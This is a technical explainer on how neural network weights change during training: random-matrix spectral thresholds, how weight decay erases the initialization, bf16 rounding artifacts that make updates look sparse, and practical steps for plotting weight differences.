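The output layer also differed between the two parametrizations. Yang and colleagues measured the size of this layer's response to the hidden activations, as a fraction of the largest response the spectral norm of its weights allowed. This fraction starts at order 1/√n. Under the maximal update parametrization it grew to order one, so the output weights became aligned with the features. It remained of order 1/√n under the neural tangent parametrization.

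A direct way to check for feature learning is to measure the activations. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) recommends a coordinate check, which tests whether the sums entering each layer's activation function stay at a constant scale as the width grows. It warns against relying on a popular indirect sign, that the same learning rate works best at every width, because this can happen even when some layers aren't learning features.

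### When the spectrum reveals the change

The change in the worked example is clear in the singular values, although it is invisible in a heatmap. Before training, the largest singular value of the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is about 2. Adding an outer product of strength 3 raises it to about 3.3.

This figure comes from random matrix theory. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove a general formula for adding a few fixed directions to a large random matrix. For a square n by n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, and one added direction of strength θ, it becomes:

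```
largest singular value ≈ θ + 1/θ   if θ > 1
largest singular value ≈ 2         if θ ≤ 1
```

A simple calculation comes close to the value of 3.3. If the input is the change's own input pattern, scaled to length one, the change produces an output of length 3 and the noise produces one of length about 1. These outputs are nearly at right angles, so their sum has length √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. Tilting the input slightly toward directions that the noise amplifies raises this to 3.33. If the change has strength 1 instead, tilting the input can raise the output length only to 2, which the noise can produce by itself.

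The singular vectors have the same threshold. The last column of the next table shows how well the top singular direction of the combined matrix recovers the pattern that training added. It gives the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect recovery.

| Strength θ | Typical entry of the change | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
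| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.0011 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.0015 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

These are limits for very large matrices. In a matrix of finite size, the singular values fluctuate a little, so a change just above the threshold would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The threshold is half the spectral norm of the noise for any square random matrix of this kind. For an n × m matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ, the threshold is σ·(nm)^(1/4).

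Each direction has to pass the threshold separately. Ten directions of strength 0.9 have a combined Frobenius norm of 2.8, almost as large as the single direction of strength 3, but they would leave the largest singular value at about 2. They could still matter to the network, because an input of +1s and −1s that matched one of them would shift the layer's outputs by about 0.9, nearly as much as the initial weights contribute.

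The theorem assumes that the added directions are independent of the random matrix. Training only approximates this, because the initial weights help determine which units are active and what errors the network makes. Even a change of strength 0.5 would raise the largest singular value from 2 to 2.5 if it lined up with the strongest direction of the initial matrix.

The threshold applies only when the initial matrix isn't available. If it is available, subtracting it from the trained matrix leaves only the change, and a direction of strength 0.9 appears as a singular value of 0.9 with no noise around it.

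### Trained matrices that look random

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) apply random matrix theory to the weights of trained networks. They model a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned part and examine its squared singular values. In the worked example, the values from the noise would fill the range from 0 to 4, and the value from the learned direction would stand apart at about 11.

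Martin and Mahoney call a matrix "random-like" if its whole spectrum fits the prediction for pure noise. They point out that a network with such matrices can still classify new data fairly accurately, because the matrices contain a learned part that is too weak to show in the spectrum. The outer product of strength 0.9 is a simple example of such a part.

As the learned part gets stronger, singular values first gather at the edge of the noise and then separate from it. Martin and Mahoney found this pattern of a random bulk with a few separate spikes in LeNet5, a digit-recognition network. For a single learned direction, they give the same kind of threshold and formula as Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi.

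Changing the batch size could also move a network from one pattern to another. In a small version of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 changed the spectra of the fully connected layers from random-like to "heavy-tailed", with several stages in between. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, large singular values trail off gradually, with no clear boundary between noise and signal. The random-like networks had learned something, but less than those trained with smaller batches, which were more accurate on new data.

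Nearly all the large networks that Martin and Mahoney examined, including the full AlexNet and InceptionV3, had heavy-tailed spectra. A model of intact noise plus a few added directions doesn't describe these matrices well. The noise in their model is a random matrix fitted to the spectrum, not the recorded initialization. A random-looking bulk is therefore consistent with surviving initial weights but doesn't prove they survived, since many unrelated updates could also add up to something that looks random.

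### Optimizers that change every direction

The gap between entry size and spectral norm depends on updates having a low stable rank, and some newer optimizers deliberately raise the stable rank. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2025) take the singular value decomposition of the gradient, keep its singular directions, and set all the singular values equal. This method is used by Muon, an optimizer that has set speed records for training small language models.

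For an n by n layer, an update with n singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of √n and entries of typical size 1/√n. Both are of the same order as in the initial matrix, so a moderate number of steps can visibly change the heatmap. This requires a large enough batch, because in a fully connected network the rank of the gradient can't exceed the number of examples in the batch.

Bernstein and Newhouse demonstrated the effect by watermarking the initial weights. They set entries of a hidden matrix to zero in the shape of a letter "a". They trained the network, which had width 1,024, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with batches of 1,024 images, at ten learning rates. For comparison, they trained with ordinary gradient updates, rescaled so that both methods became unstable at about the same learning rate.

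With the equalized updates, the letter disappeared at the highest stable learning rate, and training accuracy was higher than with ordinary updates. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* concludes that how far a wide network's weights move depends on the optimizer. A static heatmap is therefore less surprising after ordinary gradient descent than after training with Muon at a high learning rate.

### Long training and large batches

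The spectral condition describes how sizes scale with width, but it doesn't limit how much the weights can change over a long training run. Suppose each step adds an outer product of spectral norm s to an n × n weight matrix, in a direction unrelated to all the earlier ones. After T steps, the Frobenius norm of the total change is s·√T, and a typical entry is s·√T/n. This equals the typical initial weight, 1/√n, when T = n/s². For a layer of width 1,000 and steps of size 0.1, that takes 100,000 steps. Doubling the width doubles the number of steps, but at any fixed width, a long enough run can make the total change much larger than the initial weights.

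Yang and colleagues note that their theory strictly applies only when the number of training steps is small relative to the network's width. They were surprised that its predictions held up so well in their experiment, which ran for 10,000 steps, more than twice the largest width.

The theory also assumes that updates don't cancel the existing weights and that the batch size stays fixed as the network gets wider. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) still relies on the first assumption. *Extending μP* calls the fixed batch size a limitation, because practitioners often use larger batches for larger models.

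Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested these assumptions while training LLaMA language models. For a single layer and a single step, they write:

```
relative change in outputs = (update alignment / weight alignment) × relative change in weights
```

The changes are measured in Frobenius norm. An alignment close to 1 means that the rows of a matrix point in nearly the same directions as the layer's inputs. In theory, random weights have an alignment of about 1/√n at the start of training, while an update from one example has an alignment of 1, so the update's alignment is about √n times larger. In the worked example, n is 1000 and the weights changed by 9.5 percent. Multiplying by √1000 gives an output change of 300 percent, which matches the shift of 3 in outputs of typical size 1.

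In the LLaMA runs, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at both widths that Kosson and colleagues compared. After that, a step that changed a layer's outputs by 1 percent also had to change its weights by about 1 percent. So for most of training, a tiny relative change in the layer's weights could not produce a much larger one in its features.

Kosson and colleagues attribute part of the fall to large batches. An example's own contribution to the update matches its activations perfectly, while the contributions of other examples match them only by chance. If the examples are unrelated, each of the others has an effect about √n times weaker, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, but the combined effect of B examples grows as √B. Their batches contained 1,048,576 tokens (pieces of text) and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so by this estimate the other tokens' combined effect is about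 13 times as large as a token's own. Early in training, different examples push the weights in similar directions, so a large batch acts much like a small one, but this agreement fades.

The weights' alignment with the inputs can also change. As updates accumulate and weight decay shrinks what remains of the initialization, recent updates make up more and more of the weight matrix. If those updates align with the inputs about as well as the current update does, the ratio between the weights' alignment and the current update's alignment is close to 1.

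## How weight decay erases the initialization

A trained matrix can look like its starting values because training was lazy, or because the useful changes are spread thinly over many weights. Over a long training run, however, the initialization can disappear almost completely, mainly because weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Plotting the difference between such weights and their full initialization shows noise that training had already removed.

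### The cumulative weight decay

Many language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. It then subtracts η·g, where g is the gradient after Adam's rescaling. Two steps from the initialization give

```
W1 = (1 − η₁λ)·W0 − η₁·g₁
W2 = (1 − η₂λ)·(1 − η₁λ)·W0 − (1 − η₂λ)·η₁·g₁ − η₂·g₂
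```

The second step shrinks both what remained of W0 and the update from the first step. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, continue this substitution to step T:

```
W_T = c·W0 − Σₜ cₜ·ηₜ·gₜ

c  = product of (1 − ηᵢλ) over all steps
cₜ = product of (1 − ηᵢλ) over the steps after t
```

They call these products the cumulative weight decay. The final weights are the initial weights times c, plus the sum of the updates, each shrunk by the weight decay applied after it. Because ηλ is tiny, c is very close to exp(−λ × mean learning rate × number of steps). A schedule that rises and falls therefore gives nearly the same c as a constant learning rate with the same mean.

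With a decay of 0.1 and a mean learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003 percent of the initialization:

| Steps | Share of W0 in the trained weights (c) | Share of W0 in the plain difference (c − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | −26% |
| 23,000 | 50% | −50% |
| 100,000 | 5% | −95% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost −100% |

Bordt and colleagues also prove that c falls to ε or below once the number of steps reaches ln(1/ε) divided by the product of the weight decay and the mean learning rate. With these settings, the initialization shrinks to 1 percent of its original size after about 154,000 steps.

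Early updates fade in the same way. At a constant learning rate, an update made halfway through the run of 100,000 steps keeps about 22 percent of its original size, so even a perfectly corrected picture of a long run shows recent updates more strongly than equally large early ones. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) describes AdamW weights as a moving average of updates, with a memory that lasts for a fraction 1/(ηλT) of the run, which here is a third, or about 33,000 steps. A shorter memory removes the initialization sooner but averages over fewer updates, so more noise from individual batches stays in the weights.

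### What plain subtraction leaves in the picture

If U stands for the sum of decayed updates, the trained weights are c·W0 + U. Subtracting W0 gives

```
W_T − W0 = U − (1 − c)·W0
```

The difference contains a faded negative of the initial noise. The small matrix from the first section shows the effect. Suppose that decay has reduced its initial weights to 74 percent and that U equals the change from the first training example:

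```
        U                  W_T − W0
0.00  -0.06  -0.08     -0.13   0.15  -0.16
0.00   0.03   0.04      0.05  -0.13  -0.19
0.00  -0.06  -0.08      0.18  -0.03  -0.18
```

The plaid pattern and the blank column have disappeared. A reader would probably conclude that training had changed the first column a lot, even though its updates were zero.

Weight decay also makes the singular values of the plain difference harder to interpret. In the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 example, which had no weight decay, subtracting the initialization left a learned direction of strength 0.9 with no noise around it. If c is 5 percent, plain subtraction leaves 95 percent of the initial noise, and a direction must be stronger than 0.95 to stand out, so the direction of strength 0.9 is hidden again. It would be obvious in the trained matrix itself, where only 5 percent of the initial noise remains. Whenever c is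 below one half, the plain difference contains more of the initial noise than the trained weights do.

The repair is to subtract the part of the initialization that is still there:

```
W_T − c·W0 = U
```

For fine-tuning, W0 is the pretrained checkpoint and c covers only the fine-tuning steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink the pretrained weights by about 0.1 percent. This is usually negligible, but it could matter if fine-tuning moved the weights by only 1 percent, as in Kowsher and Chen's experiments. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix, so c is exactly 1 for that matrix.

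### Finding the right factor

A researcher who knows the decay strength and the learning rate at every step can calculate c directly. Otherwise, a least-squares fit finds the multiple of W0 that comes closest to the trained weights:

```
c_fit = Σ(W_T × W0) / Σ(W0²) = c + Σ(U × W0) / Σ(W0²)
```

Each sum runs over all entries of the matrix. The last term measures how much the updates overlap with the initialization. In the small example, this term is 0.052/2.85, or about 0.02, so the fit gives 0.76 instead of 0.74.

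Chance overlap is much smaller in a large matrix. If U is unrelated to W0 and has the same Frobenius norm, the fitted and scheduled values of c for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix typically differ by only about 0.001. A larger gap suggests that the updates systematically reinforced or canceled the initial weights. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a related kind of reinforcement in Pythia-70M, a small language model trained with a decay of 0.01. While the weights were growing, the main force was the alignment of updates with the existing weights, with a measured share of 88 to 94 percent. Early in training, the existing weights are still mostly the initialization, so this alignment would make the fitted c larger than the scheduled one.

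If training strengthens a layer by enlarging all its initial weights, the fitted factor subtracts that growth along with the leftover initialization, while the scheduled c leaves it in the visualization. The fit is better for removing visible noise, but the schedule is better for recovering the sum of the updates the optimizer made.

The scheduled value can also be wrong for practical reasons. Developers often exempt some parameters, such as biases, from decay, and for those c is 1. If the decay is added to the loss as a penalty rather than applied as a separate step, Adam rescales it along with the rest of the gradient, and the formula no longer holds exactly. The learning rate in the training code may differ from the documented one.

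### A check on rows that training never used

We can test the formula almost directly on some models. The first matrix of a language model has one row per token, and developers often add unused padding rows to round up its size. These rows receive no gradient from the data, so only weight decay can change them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined the padding rows in three variants of Pythia-160M, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They compared each row after step 1 with the same row at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. The cosine similarity was always above 0.999999997, so each row had shrunk without changing direction. A plain difference would show noise in these rows even though the training data never affected them, but a scaled subtraction with the right factor would leave them blank.

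The comparison was part of a check on whether the three variants had different initializations, as their documentation stated. At step 0, their random weights differed from the original model's by a relative distance of about √2, as expected for independent random matrices. But by step 1 they matched the original model's weights exactly, apparently because something had reset them. The padding rows confirmed that the final models were trained from the step 1 weights, so anyone who used the step 0 checkpoint as the reference would have subtracted the wrong initial weights.

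Padding rows can also reveal the learning rate schedule. Tang and colleagues retrained the model with two versions of the training software, and the rows shrank more with the newer version. The older version reached its minimum learning rate at around step 115,000 and stayed there, while the newer one kept lowering the rate until the end. The sum of the learning rates was about 6 percent higher with the newer version. In the example above, an increase of that size would reduce the surviving share after 100,000 steps from 5.0 to 4.2 percent.

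If a matrix has padding rows and the optimizer decays them like the other rows, dividing their final length by their initial length gives c without a schedule or a fit. Updates that happened to align with W0 would not affect this ratio, because the padding rows receive no gradient updates.

### How much survives in large models

Bordt and colleagues calculated the cumulative weight decay for three training runs from their learning rates and decay settings:

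| Model | Calculated result at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 124-million-parameter model | the initialization's share is still well above zero |
| OLMo 7B | updates from the first 40% of training have decayed to about zero |
| Llama 3 405B | updates from the first 10% of training have decayed to about zero |

They trained the small model themselves, on about 37 billion tokens. OLMo 7B and Llama 3 405B are large open-weight language models from 2024, and for Llama they had to assume a weight decay of 0.1. The initialization precedes every update, so where the early updates have vanished, its direct contribution must have vanished too. For the two large models, subtracting the full initialization would add almost all of the original noise, with its sign reversed, to weights that no longer contain it.

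These are calculations from training settings, not measurements of the weights. They cover only the direct contribution of W0, so they would leave out any part of the initialization that the updates reinforced.

### Direct trace and indirect influence

The term c·W0 is the initialization's direct contribution to the final weights. The initialization also sets where training starts, which affects every gradient that follows, so different random starts generally lead to different final weights even when c is zero. Similarly, Bordt and colleagues point out that examples from early in training can still affect the final model after their own updates have decayed away, because they changed the path that training took.

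To test how closely the two kinds of influence are connected, they inserted benchmark questions into the training data of the 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times, then continued training on other text with four different decay strengths. Stronger decay made the model forget the questions faster, and in every case its advantage on them disappeared faster than cumulative weight decay alone would shrink the earlier weights. The model also forgot without weight decay, since later updates can overwrite earlier ones. These experiments tested only memorized questions, so they don't show that the influence of the random start fades equally fast.

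In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured a different part of that influence, how the scale of the initial weights affects the trained network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs, multiplying the usual standard deviation of the initial weights by one of 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They tested every combination of these factors with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

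Their measure is the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst initial scales:

| Optimizer, batch size 128 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |

With stochastic gradient descent (plain gradient descent on random batches), test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although all of these networks classified more than 99.5 percent of their training images correctly. Extending training to 5,000 passes left the gap essentially unchanged, though this check used only one seed.

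The low learning rate was deliberate, and other settings reduced the effect of the initialization. At batch size 128, raising the learning rate to 0.1 cut the accuracy gap to 8.1 points. A rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.01 on the squared weights cut it to 0.3. With a standard recipe that combined a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the networks with the smallest and largest initial scales both reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

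Das and colleagues explain the penalty's effect by the sum of ηλ over all steps, which is also the exponent in the formula for c. The gap was still 17.4 points when the sum was about 0.94, and it was below one point when the sum was about 4.7. If the penalty acted like AdamW's decay, c would be 39 percent at the first sum and 1 percent at the second.

However, the Adam results show that a network can become nearly insensitive to its initial scale while W0 remains in its final weights. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so c was exactly 1. AdamW's decay was only 0.0001, which by the formula above leaves c at about 0.995. Both optimizers nearly removed the effect of initial scale on accuracy by adding updates, not by shrinking W0, so subtracting W0 from the final weights would still be the right way to recover the updates in these networks. The experiments cover image networks with batch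 normalization, which makes a layer's output insensitive to the overall scale of its weights, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

### Signs and behavior that outlast training

The signs of the initial weights can last longer than their scale. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, trained a language model from random weights and measured the share whose sign differed from their initial sign. If the initial signs had no influence, this share would be about half. It rose early in training but typically stayed well below that. They also found that in three published models, including TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, the singular values of the sign matrices closely matched those of random sign matrices. They conclude that this randomness is largely inherited from the initialization.

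Weight decay can't flip a weight's sign by itself, because it multiplies each weight by a positive number. It only shrinks the weight, which makes it easier for later updates to push it past zero. If the weights are normally distributed and U is unrelated to W0 but equal to it in size, about 30 percent of signs would differ from initialization at c = 74 percent, and about 48 percent at c = 5 percent. If a run with a very small c still kept most of its signs, the updates would have to be correlated with the initialization.

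In Sakai and Ichikawa's explanation, a weight must pass close to zero to change sign, and most weights rarely get that close. Their theorem assumes that nothing pulls weights toward zero strongly enough to bring them back there repeatedly. In experiments with models from about 30 million to over 10 billion parameters, sign changes were rarer in larger models. This is evidence that the initialization still matters in some large models, although a weight can keep its sign while its size changes a lot.

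The random initialization can also affect a model's behavior. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained language models random sequences of tokens and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. One untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters ranked the same token first for up to 10.2 percent of the sequences, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. With a different random seed, a different token came first most often. Enough of this bias remained after training to distinguish models that differed only in their seeds.

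Tang and colleagues found a less consistent effect. They trained "student" models on number sequences written by "teacher" models that preferred a particular animal, and tested whether the students acquired the preference. In Pythia-160M, the student's preference exceeded that of every control model in 47 percent of runs when the student and teacher shared an initialization but not the order of their training data, and in 16 percent when they shared the order but not the initialization. In a second family of models, based on OLMo, sharing an initialization gave no such advantage over sharing the training text. None of these behavioral tests can distinguish a remaining direct trace of the initialization from its indirect influence.

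### Structure in the raw weights

When the initial noise is small or has decayed, structure can appear in the trained weights even if the initial weights aren't subtracted. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the usual initial standard deviation, 1/√n for a layer with n inputs, with a smaller one, 1/n. For 2,048 inputs, these are 0.022 and 0.0005.

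Heatmaps showed the cosine similarity between every pair of rows in two matrices from the model's first layer. With the smaller initialization, groups of rows pointed in similar directions early in training, which produced clear blocks in the heatmap. The blocks faded as the rows' directions became more varied. With the usual initialization, the heatmap stayed diffuse. Consistent with this, the stable rank fell steeply and then rose with the smaller initialization, but declined slowly from a high value with the usual one.

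The smaller initialization also improved performance. At first, the reduction in loss shrank as models grew, from about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters to 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced this to a small constant in the normalization layers, which hid the difference in scale, and to the architecture's tendency to attend too much to the first token. After they addressed both, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks was 25.0 percent with the smaller initialization, compared with 22.5 percent with the usual one. Going below 1/n increased the loss because the layers then contributed too little to the signal passing through the network.

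A small initialization also makes plain subtraction safer. The error it introduces is (1 − c)·W0, which can't be larger than W0 itself.

Weight decay can produce a similar alignment from a large initialization. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a network with one input and 200 hidden ReLU units on four examples. The network first fitted the data lazily, with its tangent kernel nearly unchanged, and its training error reached its minimum at epoch 447. Weight decay then shrank the units until their sizes leveled off around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the surviving units had formed groups, with the units in each group pointing in nearly the same direction, and the network's function was much closer to the one that had generated the data.

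Weight decay alone shrinks a unit without changing its direction. Xu and colleagues show that a unit inactive on every example simply gets smaller, as the padding rows in Pythia did. For active units, decay leaves a small error in the network's output that never quite disappears, and the gradients from this error slowly rotate the units toward shared directions.

They observed a related pattern in a transformer trained on a synthetic task. With a decay of 0.8, the norms of two first-layer attention matrices shrank and their rows aligned, which was visible in similarity heatmaps of the raw weights. The model was also much more accurate on combinations missing from its training data than a model trained without decay. The mathematical analysis covers only the two-layer network, so the transformer result is an observation on one small task, with a decay eight times as strong as in the worked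 example above.

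## How to plot a weight change

A heatmap of the difference between two matrices of the same shape can look convincing even if the matrices are unrelated. It can also be blank where training did change the weights. The steps below are in the order a researcher would carry them out, and each prevents an error that might not be visible in the finished plot.

### Step 1: Check that the later weights descend from the reference

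The cosine similarity of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is close to 1 if one matrix is a slightly changed copy of the other. For two unrelated random matrices with N entries each, it is typically within about 1/√N of zero, which is 0.001 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a case where this check mattered. The fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters, did not come from the main release of the base model. The cosine between the two was 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so they did not share an initialization, and subtracting one from the other would not show what fine-tuning changed. The model was actually fine-tuned from a late-pretraining checkpoint that the developers had published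 only as a side branch. The cosine between that checkpoint and the fine-tuned model was 0.995.

The difference between the unrelated models still looked plausible. Its stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum possible, compared with 0.080 for the real fine-tuning change and 0.336 for random noise. Its size would have been a better warning, because two unrelated matrices with equal norms differ by about 141 percent of that norm, while the real change was 9.8 percent of the norm of the weights.

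If a change is unrelated to the reference weights and r times their size, the cosine should be

```
cosine = 1/√(1 + r²)
```

An r of 0.098 gives a cosine of 0.995, which matches Altaf's measurement. All seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf examined had cosines of at least 0.99. Models trained much further, to specialize in code or mathematics, had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases. These lower values are still far above chance, so they indicate that the models descend from those bases.

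The check is weaker for networks trained from scratch. If weight decay has reduced the initialization W0 to 5 percent of its original size and the updates add up to a matrix as large as the original W0, the cosine between the trained weights and W0 is only about 0.05. After even more decay, the cosine would be too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher could compare successive checkpoints instead.

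A cosine near zero doesn't always mean that two networks behave differently. The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units, along with the matching columns of the next matrix, leaves the network's output unchanged. Here are the effects of swapping the first two units in the small matrix from the first section:

```
        W0                   After the swap              Difference
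 0.50  -0.80   0.30      -0.20   0.60   0.90      -0.70   1.40   0.60
-0.20   0.60   0.90       0.50  -0.80   0.30       0.70  -1.40  -0.60
-0.70  -0.10   0.40      -0.70  -0.10   0.40       0.00   0.00   0.00
```

The difference has a Frobenius norm of 2.37, compared with 1.69 for W0 and 0.15 for the change from the first training example. It is also a single outer product, which gives it a plaid pattern that a reader could easily mistake for something the network had learned.

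Networks trained from different random starts have a similar problem, because there is no reason for the first unit of one to correspond to the first unit of the other. Matching the units can undo a reordering, but it can't undo the change that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made in *The Path Not Taken*. They rotated two connected matrices in an attention layer so that the rotations canceled, which changed the individual weights but left the layer's function exactly the same.

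### Step 2: Subtract in high precision and count the exact zeros

Developers often store language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Neighboring bf16 values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2^−6 and 2^−5, so the spacing around it is 2^−13, or about 0.00012. Rounding to the nearest value hides any change smaller than half this spacing, about 0.00006, or 0.3 percent of the weight.

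Suppose a weight starts at 0.02 and training adds 0.00001 at every step. If the weight is stored only in bf16, rounding erases each update, and after 1,000 steps the weight is still 0.02 instead of 0.03. If a master copy is kept in the 32-bit format fp32, the updates accumulate, and a bf16 copy moves to its next value after about seven steps.

Altaf's first fine-tuning runs stored the weights in bf16, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded these runs because the measured change was an artifact of rounding. The replacement runs used fp32 weights, and no more than about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

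Counting the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero reveals this problem in published models too. In most of the instruction-tuned models that Altaf examined, 1.5 to 3.1 percent of the entries were zero. The share was 14 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 39 percent for the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, and 52 percent for its final reinforcement learning stage. The changes in those two OLMo stages were less than half a percent of the size of the weights, so rounding could hide much of them.

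Counting the zeros in the weight difference works only if both files use the same number format. If one is in fp32 and the other in bf16, rounding alone makes nearly every entry differ, so a low count of zeros is little evidence that training changed most of the weights.

The calculation should use fp32 even when both files are in bf16. For example, if weight decay during fine-tuning has shrunk the pretrained weights by 0.1 percent, the corrected subtraction multiplies them by 0.999. In bf16, each result rounds back to the original weight, because 0.1 percent of any weight is less than half the spacing between neighboring bf16 values.

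Storing weights in a coarser format can exaggerate changes as well as hide them. *Draw Once* (2026) examines converting bf16 models to FP8, an eight-bit format. About one weight in sixteen falls exactly midway between two FP8 values, so even a tiny update can change its stored value by a whole step. For weights near 0.02, a step is about 0.002, or a tenth of the weight.

Some software might also round weights up or down at random. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) proposes doing this with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A weight that has moved a quarter of the way to the next bf16 value has a one in four chance of appearing to have moved the whole way. In a heatmap of a copy rounded this way, individual cells would be unreliable, but averages over many cells would be close to correct.

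### Are reinforcement learning changes really sparse?

Rounding is central to a dispute about how language models change after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for better ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. They concluded that reinforcement learning updates only a small subnetwork.

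To test this, they repeated two training runs with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. In the resulting models, 94.0 and 90.5 percent of the weights were within 0.00001 of the originals, and both models scored at least as well as the originals on every test. The subnetworks were also fairly consistent. When two runs differed only in their random seeds, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance.

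Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing of bf16 values depends on the size of the weight. Around 0.001 the spacing is only about 0.000008, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. They used a relative tolerance instead, which for bf16 weights amounts to exact equality:

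| Share of weights unchanged | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, fixed tolerance | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact equality | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% |

The two surveys covered largely different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the tolerance. Both found a large gap between the two kinds of training.

The two papers disagree more about why most weights appear unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues describe most weights as untouched throughout training. If that were true, raising the learning rate would not move them, but when Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

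*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured gradients while training five models on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent kept the same bf16 value. The learning rate was 0.000003, which is roughly the size of one Adam step. A step has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight to change its bf16 value, so most single steps don't change the bf16 values of weights larger than about 0.0008. The paper also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in fp32 eliminates the sparsity of the updates.

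The experiments with frozen weights are compatible with this explanation because they show only that the models did not need the hidden changes, not that those changes were zero.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates toward certain regions, while rounding hides the smaller updates elsewhere. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrices of one attention layer, 58 percent of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance.

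But rounding alone could produce some of this agreement. All five runs started from the same weights, and small weights need smaller updates to reach a new bf16 value, so even unrelated updates would tend to show up in the same cells. Zhu and colleagues did find that the changed weights overlapped with the smallest ones more than chance would predict. They also rotated or reordered the attention weights in two layers before training, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers. But this also moved the small weights, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

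In a heatmap of weight changes from reinforcement learning, a blank cell therefore means that the weight's total change was so small that rounding removed it. Training may still have updated the weight.

### Step 3: Choose the units and the color range

On a scale of 256 colors from −0.1 to 0.1, each color covers about 0.0008. A weight change of 0.001 therefore shifts a pixel by about one color, while a starting weight of 0.03 is 38 colors from the middle. Subtracting the starting weights allows a much narrower scale. If it runs from −0.003 to 0.003, a change of 0.001 is 43 colors from the middle.

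The simplest choice is to plot the absolute change, ΔW. Dividing each entry by its starting value usually gives a misleading picture, because some starting values are close to zero. If every weight changes by 0.001, a weight that started at 0.02 changes by 5 percent and one that started at 0.0001 changes by 1,000 percent. In a matrix whose starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same change would exceed 100 percent in about 4 percent of the cells. The brightest cells would mark the smallest starting weights, even though every weight changed by the same amount.

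A safer relative measure divides the whole change matrix by a single number, such as the standard deviation of the matrix's reference weights. This preserves the pattern of the change and makes layers with different scales comparable.

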